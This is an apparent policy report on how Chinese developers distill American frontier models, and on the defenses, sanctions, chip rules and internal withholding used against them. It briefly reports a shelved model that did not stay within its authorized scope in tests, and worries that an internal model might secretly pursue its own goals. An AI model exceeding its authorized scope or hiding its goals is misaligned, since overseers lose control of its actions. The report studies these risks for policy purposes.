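Finally, a student does not have to learn everything from the teacher. *Adversarial Distillation* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) notes that a copier's results depend partly on how many outputs it obtains and how much computing power it has for training. RL can make up for some missing data, and in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments it erased the advantage of training on full hidden traces. If that holds for larger models, the new defenses protect the part of the output that a well-equipped copier needs least, though a copier short of chips has fewer ways to make up for losing it.

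### What honest customers lose

Even with a false positive rate below 0.1%, many of the requests a classifier blocks could come from ordinary customers, because most traffic is honest. Suppose that one request in a thousand comes from a distiller and that the classifier catches every one. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would block 1,000 requests from distillers and 999 from ordinary customers in every million, so about half of the blocked requests would be honest. If only one request in ten thousand came from a distiller, ten out of eleven would be. Anthropic's real rate may be well below 0.1%, and it can look at whole accounts before it bans anyone, which should make wrongful bans rarer.

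Hidden reasoning also makes a model harder to supervise. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them when a model works on its own for a long time. The reasoning doesn't always reflect what the model is doing, but he thinks it is often the first sign that something is going wrong. A customer who sees only a summary may notice too late to stop a destructive action. He also says that when a user edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the stored reasoning that follows it. Ordinary software sometimes edits long conversations for harmless reasons, such as shortening them, and its users may then get worse results.

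Some customers have permission to distill a provider's models. CNAS (2026), a Washington security policy think tank, points out that OpenAI sells distillation tools to businesses. A company using such a tool to make a cheaper model for one narrow job would generate large numbers of similar requests and save the answers. A provider therefore cannot treat bulk collection as proof of theft, and has to judge who the customer is and what it plans to do with the data. Regional limits apply regardless of either, so they shut out honest users in China along with unauthorized distillers.

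### Sanctions, chips and China's response

The American government has mostly responded to distillation with warnings. In the first half of 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum on the adversarial distillation of American models. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) quotes the memorandum's description of APIs as an "unprotected pipeline" for American intellectual property. The NSA, CISA and FBI issued their advisory in September.

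Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, doubts that chip controls can help much, since they don't stop the flow of model outputs. He accepts that copying will happen and proposes taking advantage of the delay by giving the American military exclusive use of important new models for a period before release, with payments to make up for the developers' lost sales. He concedes that a rival could send hundreds of thousands of queries within days of the release, but argues that leading developers release new models every four to six months, so the United States would be launching the next one by the time a rival had finished copying.

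Just Security's article argues that companies caught distilling currently face almost no consequences, and it calls for penalties that escalate. The government would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled American goods. If they continued, a new executive order would bar American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training and would sanction the individuals and proxy services involved. The last step would be full blocking sanctions on the companies. At each stage the government would state what they had to do to have the penalties lifted, such as dismantling their networks of fake accounts.

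The legal threshold for a listing is fairly low. The government needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company threatens American security or foreign policy. Other laws fit less well. It is unclear whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets. Using false credentials might break computer fraud law, but prosecutors could rarely reach defendants in China.

The plan faces serious objections. China could restrict exports of critical minerals, and the United States has little domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths. The plan would also disrupt businesses and governments that have built Chinese models into their work. And American developers trained their models on data scraped from the internet, sometimes in ways that may have broken rules, which makes their complaint look hypocritical.

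Experience with the Entity List gives another reason for doubt. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. Z.ai has since released some of the strongest open-weight models, and Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. The listing had nothing to do with distillation, so Z.ai could not have escaped it by stopping, but the case does suggest that a listing alone does not cripple a developer. Other listed Chinese technology companies have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks.

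Fears of new listings spread in late summer 2026. Zhou reported in mid-October that the U.S. government had not listed any company over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it. The government was relying on the companies' technical defenses, limits on its purchases of Chinese models, and support for American open-weight models.

China defends distillation as standard practice, and its officials made no concrete commitments when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July. The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) also reports that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, so a general ban would work against China's own industrial policy. In September China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Some Chinese researchers worry that relying too heavily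 on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

On November 16 Washington announced new limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, two days before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen where Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet. The meeting did not delay the rule, which took effect on November 19, the last day of the summit. It requires licenses for arrangements that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from American chips in overseas data centers. Renting chips this way had been those companies' largest source of good chips.

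The rule could limit copying more than its subject suggests, because a follower that can no longer see its teacher's reasoning needs its own computing power to make up the loss through RL. But the rule gives Chinese developers little reason to stop distilling, because it applies to Chinese companies in general and would still cover a developer that stopped.

A week after the summit, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had not released GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November as planned. An unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek's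 flagship as stalled too. This is the most direct evidence yet that the defenses have slowed a follower, but it rests on anonymous accounts. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 on November 23, building on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This forecast concerns chips rather than distillation, but a longer interval would also increase the measured lag. A company's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. Moonshot's average lag would therefore grow by about three months even if each new model came as close to the frontier on its release day as before.

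## What happens to the lead when the best model is kept inside?

Nobody can distill a model they cannot query, so a leader could prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself. In 2026 the leading American developers did this only in part. They put most of their strongest models on general sale within about two months of announcing them, often with dangerous capabilities blocked, and withheld a few entirely. If they withheld more models, or withheld them for longer, they would lose sales and data, and followers would still gain some of the withheld models' capabilities by other routes.

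### What each kind of withholding leaves to copy

If the leader delays releasing its best model, a follower can't distill it until sales begin, but can then distill all of it. Each extra month before release therefore delays the follower's copy by about a month.

Releasing a model only to selected users leaves copiers very little to train on. In May 2026 about 40 organizations had access to Claude Mythos Preview (Divya, 2026, *Anthropic's secretive Mythos AI appears inside Claude code, then vanishes*). Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon through a program called Fairwind. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets each organization, admits only approved teams and forbids them to share or resell access. A copier would have to break into one of these organizations or recruit someone there. Some of the users' results become public. Anthropic said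 that Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in under a month, and software makers usually publish their fixes. But a fix shows only what the model found, not how it searched, so it makes poor training data.

Releasing the best model with some capabilities removed leaves followers the most to copy. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks tasks in high-risk fields, while only a few trusted partners get Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, when Fable 5's classifiers flag a prompt about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. A follower that distills Fable 5 can train on the new model's outputs for nearly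 everything else, including programming. Finding vulnerabilities depends heavily on programming skill, so the follower could probably recover part of the blocked ability by training its student model on cyber tasks with RL.

If a lab never releases its best model, competitors cannot distill it directly. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it calls Model 2, which appears to be stronger than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and that the company has no plans to release it.

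### Release dates in 2026

Developers rarely publish the date their staff began using a model, but Mythos Preview is an exception. Anthropic's staff reportedly had an early version from February 24, and the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks, is dated April 7. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, confirms that Anthropic deployed the model internally before giving it to a small set of customers.

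Most of the other dates come from launch announcements and news reports. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, giving it to selected organizations and promising it to paying ChatGPT users within days (AFP, 2026, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*). Google released Argon more widely on October 13 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

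| Model | First internal use | Release to selected users | General release | Kept from ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24 | April 7 | none | the whole model |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | not published | June (Mythos 5) | June 9 (Fable 5) | help with biology, chemistry, cyber and some AI development |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | by July 15 | none | none planned | the whole model |
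| GPT-6 Astra | by mid-August | September 3 | September | advanced cyber help |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | by late September | none | planned for October, then shelved | the whole model |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not published | none reported | November 17 | some high-risk cyber help |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not published | September 30 | October 13, paid users only | none reported |

Followers could not buy a model of Mythos Preview's class until Fable 5 went on sale, 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced and 105 days after staff first used it. Fable 5 is a newer model, so these figures measure the wait for similar ability, not for Mythos Preview itself, which never went on general sale. The wait for Argon was 13 days. During that time, Google kept testing it with a small group of partners and government users, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses,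 and paid users*.

Canceling a release can also matter little if a successor follows soon. In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so if the newer model can do whatever the shelved one could, followers were delayed by only weeks. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI made GPT-6.2 by training GPT-6.1 further. Google likewise dropped a planned Gemini 3.5 Pro and released Argon instead, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*.

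### Are internal and public models drifting apart?

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, predicted that leading AI companies would increasingly keep their best models inside. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive staff an AI company has. Once a model can do their work, the company may gain more from using it to speed up its own research than from selling it, and selling it would give rivals the same help. Companies have a further reason to keep good models and information from competitors if they believe that whoever first builds AI that matches people in every area will win most of the market. According to the primer, some systems may never be used outside the company.

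Four months later, the AI policy researchers Delaney and Acharya made much the same argument in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). It opens with a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that OpenAI would not release for months. They expected the gap between internal and public capability to widen as AI took over more of AI research.

The record since then gives this prediction mixed support. Long delays began before the prediction, as when OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about seven months. Stix and colleagues add that OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a voice-cloning system, in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's launch. Among flagship models in 2026, none of the delays that outsiders can date is as long.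 But most dates of first internal use are missing, and a short delay matters more when progress is fast.

OpenAI has also sold the kind of model that, under this argument, companies will keep inside. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for AI self-improvement, its measure of how much a model can speed up AI development. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists its token prices at 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. The same announcement mentions that many OpenAI employees use GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper public model, as their default, but this is marketing and doesn't show what OpenAI's researchers use for their hardest work.

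Model 2 is the best evidence on the other side. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. But the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5, so a lead of several points does not always mean a better model overall. Anthropic also said the improvement from Mythos 5 to Model 2 was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

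The separation has lasted longest for hacking skill. Anthropic updated both versions in September and again offered the Mythos version only through trusted access programs (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). On November 30, nearly eight months after the first outsiders got Mythos Preview, it extended Mythos 5.2 to American government security teams (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026), but ordinary customers still could not buy it. So far, leaders have kept back the skills they consider dangerous more consistently than the skills that help with AI research.

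Outsiders lack several facts that would settle the matter, including how many finished models the leaders keep internal, how good those models are, and which public models learned from them. Anthropic discloses more than the law generally requires, but even its disclosures lag behind events. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company published its August report on August 14 but covered events only up to July 15, so the report would not have to include a model that staff began using on July 16. Anthropic also said in the report that it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

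Followers may also be withholding models. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios it was quite possible that Chinese developers had very good models they had not released. He gave no evidence, but if such models exist, lags measured from release dates could overstate the real gap as well as understate it.

### Safety or advantage

How long a developer withholds a model depends partly on its motive. A developer that fears misuse can release the model once its safeguards are good enough, but one that wants to keep rivals from using the model has a reason to withhold it for as long as it is better than their own models.

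Anthropic gave a safety reason for withholding Mythos Preview. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi argues that a general release would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in nearly all the world's important software. He calls Mythos Preview the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely. He relies on Anthropic's word, but notes that the company had demonstrated many of the bugs and won the cooperation of large technology and security firms. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

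iTnews reports that when Anthropic's system detects someone trying to build a competing frontier model, it makes Fable 5 less useful to them without telling them. The blocks on biology and cybersecurity instead switch the user to Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi writes that Anthropic does not want rivals to use the model for advanced machine learning that could help them train frontier models, and he considers that legitimate. The restriction could also be a safety measure if Anthropic thinks other developers would be less careful. The restriction itself does not show which motive is stronger.

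Who gets access to a withheld model is a clue to why the developer withheld it. A developer worried about hackers has good reason to share the model with the people defending against them, as Anthropic and Google both did, while one protecting a research advantage has reason to share it with nobody outside. By this test, Mythos Preview appears to have been withheld for safety, while Model 2 could have been withheld for either reason. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release. Thezvi suggests that it may be highly specialized for internal tasks, or too capable to release because it could cause harm or speed up other developers.

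### What withholding costs the leader

A developer pays to train a model once and earns the money back by selling it many times. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $40 million, whereas answering one query costs a few cents. They use these figures to explain why one company might win the whole market. A model the company doesn't sell earns nothing toward its training cost, unless it makes the company's own work much more productive.

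The loss is the difference between what the company would earn by selling the new model and what it earns from the old one. Suppose a developer would take in $5 billion a month with its newest model and $4 billion with the previous one. A three-month delay would cost it $3 billion. If a rival's better model held its sales to $2.5 billion a month throughout the delay, the loss would be $7.5 billion. A developer that pays for its computing power out of sales would have that much less to spend on training the next model.

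The real loss may be smaller for two reasons. First, few customers may want the strongest model at its price. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, and thezvi cites its fairly low adoption as a reason to hold a stronger model back. Second, serving customers uses chips that could be running research. Anthropic included Fable 5 in subscriptions only until June 22, after which subscribers had to buy usage credits, and said it would restore the model to their plans when it had enough capacity. A leader this short of chips gains some research capacity immediately by not selling, though the lost income means fewer new chips later.

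A developer that withholds its best model also loses information. Thousands of customers try things that its own staff would not think of, and the developer learns what to fix from the failures. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, and said that it would use the data to detect new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms, not for training. Without outside users, a developer has to find these problems itself, and Stix and colleagues expect that companies will often discover the flaws of internal models only after something has gone wrong. Companies do not publish estimates of how much this information is worth, so outsiders cannot say. Releasing the model to selected users recovers a little of the information and some of the revenue.

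Rivals' behavior is probably the biggest limit on what a leader can gain by withholding its best model. Engadget reports that Argon, at its introductory price, matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the Artificial Analysis index at 60% of the cost per task. If OpenAI had kept Astra inside, many of its customers could have moved to Google, and Chinese developers could have tried to distill Argon. Withholding therefore protects only the leader's margin over the best model that anyone else sells, and the same is true of one company's defenses against distillation. The leaders could protect much more if they all withheld at the same time, but each would then gain customers by releasing its best model.

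### What governments can see

Internal use worries people who study AI governance partly because the most capable model and the company that has it could become powerful without outsiders noticing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes two dangers. A company might build its next model using one that secretly pursues its own goals, or it might gain enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions. A government that cannot see the leading company's best model also cannot judge how large the lead is.

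According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), most duties under current rules begin at external release, so companies have to disclose little while they develop a model and use it internally. Companies often fix the problems that a public release exposes, but internal use doesn't create the same pressure. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than a public release. Some definitions explicitly include internal use, so regulators might be able to act without new laws.

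The primer recommends that companies write a safety report before staff begin using a highly advanced model, and share it with selected employees and government agencies. It also recommends that each company have a team to manage internal use and a board to supervise it. Delaney and Acharya want the American government to require more information from companies about their most capable internal models, and CAISI, the government body that tests AI models, to start testing them earlier in development. Publishing information about a model could help followers, but sharing it with a government agency in confidence need not help them much.

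Some companies already do part of this. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) include a review process before internal deployment and a section on models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2.

Government action can also push companies toward secrecy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their launch, and that Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone. For a time, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the best coding model people could use, by one ranking. Anthropic was selling an updated Fable by September. Axios suggests that American companies may now hesitate to show their strongest models for fear of further intervention. A company that expects to lose access to its own market after a launch has less reason to release or even announce a model.

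### What reaches followers anyway

Theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) would completely undo the protection gained by withholding it. With enough chips, the thief could run the model, read every probability it assigns, and use training methods that closed services prevent, such as on-policy distillation. Delaney and Acharya argue that a country close behind the frontier would have to steal internal models to reach the front, because the public ones are already months old. Such a theft becomes more valuable as the leader withholds more.

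RAND, an American research organization, has a security scale that runs from SL1, which stops hobbyist hackers, to SL5, which should stop the world's most capable attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with SL2. According to Anthropic's April risk update, the company's security program protects weights against most criminals and corporate spies, but does not cover attackers backed by a state, or insiders who have lasting access to the systems that run the weights or can request temporary access. Those attackers may well have the most to gain from stealing a withheld model.

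Smaller breaches have already happened. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Such access can be enough for distillation, even without the weights. Divya also mentions earlier, unconfirmed reports that unauthorized users had briefly gained access to parts of Mythos.

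Researchers who move to a rival also take knowledge with them. They cannot legally take code or weights, but they remember which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. Knowing about a failure can save a follower as much computing power as knowing about a success. ChinaTalk counts ideas picked up in conversation among the things that let Chinese developers follow closely. Withholding a model does nothing to stop this unless the developer also limits how many of its staff know how it made the model.

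Announcing a model helps followers even if the leader withholds it. Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos Preview while almost nobody could use it, so every competitor could see what level of skill was possible and in which fields. Several companies built reasoning models within months of seeing OpenAI's o1, though they could also query o1. Stix and colleagues expect leaders to publish less as competition intensifies, and a leader that kept quiet about both its model and its methods would deny followers this help.

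Finally, a developer can use a withheld model to train smaller ones that it sells. Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 and Model 2 to generate data. If some of that data was used to train the public Claude models, a follower that distills those models indirectly gets part of Model 2's skill. Anthropic has not said whether it used the data this way, and each round of copying would probably lose some skill, especially knowledge that a smaller model has no room to store.

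How much of a larger model's skill a smaller one keeps depends on the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, at about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI has not said that it trained Sol on Astra's outputs. But if a cheap public model can come this close to the flagship, keeping only the flagship internal would protect little of the leader's advantage in programming. It would protect more of the advantage on harder or longer work, including research for the next model.

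## If models build their successors, can a follower start from the latest one?

A follower can start from the best model it can query without developing the models that led to it. This brings the follower to roughly the level of the leader's last public model. To build something better, it needs its own experiments, chips and new training data, and the leader has usually started on the same step months earlier.

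### The argument and the replies to it

Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, thought it was far from obvious that a leader whose AI improves itself would lock in its lead. Some people expect it to, and Dario Amodei has argued that this could secure the American lead over China. Whitfill's reason was that a follower could start from the leader's latest model. If OpenAI used GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8, a follower could take GPT-8 and use it to train GPT-9. The follower would then have the lead, and it would have spent far less on research because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

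If each new model cost $10 billion in research, OpenAI would have spent $30 billion by the time it had GPT-9. The follower would have spent $10 billion plus the price of using GPT-8. The follower saves more with each model it skips, so the argument matters most in a takeoff, when new models come quickly.

A follower could train its own model on GPT-8's answers, or use GPT-8 as a researcher that writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results. Training on the answers alone is unlikely to produce a model as capable as GPT-9, because it only teaches the model to imitate GPT-8. But the follower could then run many copies of the distilled model as researchers.

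Whitfill guessed that people were counting on OpenAI to ban GPT-8 from helping competitors, and asked whether anyone had shown how OpenAI could do this, legally or technically. Others replied that leaders would more likely keep their best models for internal use and sell weaker general models, models strong in one narrow field, or the products their AI makes. A leader could also limit how much outsiders use its models, which would work if automated research needs a lot of computation. Anyone who stole the weights could get around all of these measures.

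Whitfill's example also leaves out OpenAI's own next step. OpenAI has GPT-8 before anyone else, so it can start on GPT-9 first, and a follower that wants the lead has to be faster as well as cheaper. To be faster, the follower needs plenty of access to GPT-8, and GPT-8 must be usable for AI research. The step to GPT-9 must depend mainly on GPT-8 and very little on OpenAI's private code, data and experimental results. The follower also needs about as many chips as OpenAI.

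### Access and permission

Followers can start distilling a model within a day of its release, as MiniMax did. But a leader could keep a chain of models like Whitfill's entirely internal, and Anthropic may already be doing so. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the company finished training three models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. It had released none of them when METR described them in early November. If OpenAI also kept GPT-7 and GPT-8 internal, a follower would have to start from GPT-6 and pay to develop its own versions of both.

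Usage limits would restrict a follower that uses the leader's model to do research more than one that uses it to collect training data. A distiller can collect a few billion tokens once and keep them, whereas a research agent uses tokens for as long as it works. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at public prices, according to OpenAI's figures, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A follower with 200 researchers would pay about $120 million for 250 working days at the median rate and $1.15 billion at the higher one. A large company could afford the first figure, but the usage would be hard to hide because hours of work on one project are harder to scatter across thousands of accounts than separate questions are.

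A ban on helping competitors is hard to enforce because much AI research looks like ordinary programming. OpenAI's list of research tasks includes launching training runs, monitoring them and writing the code that serves models to users. A bank that trains its own fraud detector does all of these. Even a restriction like Fable 5's could miss a follower that split its project into pieces that each look harmless.

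Followers also need less help than leaders do, because much of their work is repeating what others have done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test of whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. A provider that blocked its models from reproducing papers would also block ordinary scientists from using them this way. It also couldn't block a model that the follower runs itself, whether downloaded or distilled. A distilled model is probably worst at long research projects, where its small mistakes accumulate.

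### Private knowledge and computing power

Even with full access to GPT-8, a follower would lack the methods OpenAI used to train it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Whitfill and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's capability as the result of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, defined as the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. Researchers, with the help of AI, improve efficiency by building on the efficiency they have already achieved.

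A follower that distills GPT-8 copies some of its capability but not the efficiency of OpenAI's training methods. Suppose GPT-9 takes OpenAI 100 units of compute to train, and OpenAI's methods are three times as efficient as the follower's, a gap of about one year's progress by a common estimate. The follower would need 300 units. Training on GPT-8's answers would reduce the compute needed to match GPT-8, because better data makes training more efficient, but it would help much less with getting from GPT-8's level to GPT-9's.

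The size of this private advantage is hard to judge because companies keep it secret, though Anthropic clearly thinks it is worth protecting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that explaining the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the material commercially sensitive, so safety was not the only motive.

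If McCandlish is right, querying Claude does not give competitors everything they would need to match Anthropic's pace. But an employee who changes jobs can take along knowledge that fits in a report, so that knowledge probably protects the leader for months rather than years.

The follower would also need chips to run the agents, run the experiments they propose, and train the final model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments, with similar shares at Chinese companies. A follower that skipped GPT-7 and GPT-8 would avoid many experiments, but it would still have to run those for GPT-9. The agents also use a growing share of compute. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, though probably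 from a very low base.

A good model can make up for some missing chips. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. This roughly measures the agents' value to people who already have plenty of chips. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is missing 90%, so by this estimate access to the best model would not make up the difference.

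### Finding new training signal

The leader has no stronger model to learn from, so it has to find out for itself what a better answer looks like. It can pay experts to write or grade examples, build tasks that a program can check, or have its model invent problems and practice on them. A follower can skip much of this until it reaches its teacher's level. It can have the teacher write the tasks and grade the attempts, as Anthropic found competitors doing with Claude.

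Suppose the leader's current model solves a kind of programming problem in one attempt out of 50. The leader has to generate and test 50 attempts, on average, for each correct solution it can train on. The next model learns from those solutions and succeeds nearly every time. Once the leader sells access to that model, a follower can get a correct solution with about one query, which saves about 98% of the attempts. The follower also learns which problems can be solved, so it doesn't waste effort on similar ones that nobody can solve yet.

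This advantage ends once the follower matches its teacher. To turn a copy of GPT-8 into GPT-9, the follower has to train on problems that GPT-8 solves only once in 50 attempts, and solving those costs it as much as it costs OpenAI. A follower using Whitfill's plan therefore avoids the cost of the models it skipped, but pays the full cost of getting from GPT-8 to GPT-9.

The size of the saving depends on the field. If a program can check the answers, a model can practice with little human help, and the leader mainly pays for compute. In law or medicine, the leader may need experts for every step forward, and a follower that copies their judgment through the teacher avoids their fees. When a model writes its own problems and grades itself, any mistake it cannot recognize goes into the training data. So automated training could advance quickly in programming and mathematics and much more slowly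 elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy.

Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of good data will slow the leaders. Cunningham and colleagues cite several who think it could, and others who argue that most algorithmic progress consists of getting more out of the same data. If leaders' models learn to produce most of their own training data cheaply, followers will have less to gain by copying that data.

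### The leader's head start

When AI does research, a leader can use its best model before outsiders can query it, and can run more copies than a follower can. Epoch AI describes this as an unpredictable factor that could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. In April 2026 it thought the gains from using AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and it expected that to change within a few years.

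At Anthropic, for example, this head start lasted 105 days, from its staff's first use of Mythos Preview to the general sale of a model in the same class. Anthropic finished Models 2, 3 and 4 one to two months apart. At that rate, it could finish about two more internal models before outsiders could query the first. Some of these models are probably small improvements on the last, and Anthropic has not said how much each one helped to build the next. But a follower that can start only from public models would begin work on GPT-9 at about the time the leader finished it.

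Leaders may choose not to use all of this time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose mandatory safety rules. If the leaders slowed down and the followers did not, the followers would close some of the gap.

### How much research AI does now

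The head start matters little unless the leader's models are good at research, and so far they have contributed mostly by assisting people. In September Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, a figure for August (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic put the February share at under 1% in its own post on the pace of AI development. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact level is uncertain.

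Also in September, OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a November update with the same main title, OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks of different lengths on their own:

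| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours of human work, March | 23% |
| 2 to 4 hours of human work, October | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours of human work, March | 13% |
| 4 to 8 hours of human work, October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The agents improved quickly on both lengths of task, but their performance varies just as much between kinds of work. For example, an agent that can reliably monitor a training run cannot yet be trusted to launch one.

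Faster work on tasks doesn't necessarily mean faster progress overall. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

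METR's assessment, published on November 5, is the best outside evidence. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and saw scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) adds that METR thought AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important stages of training without people.

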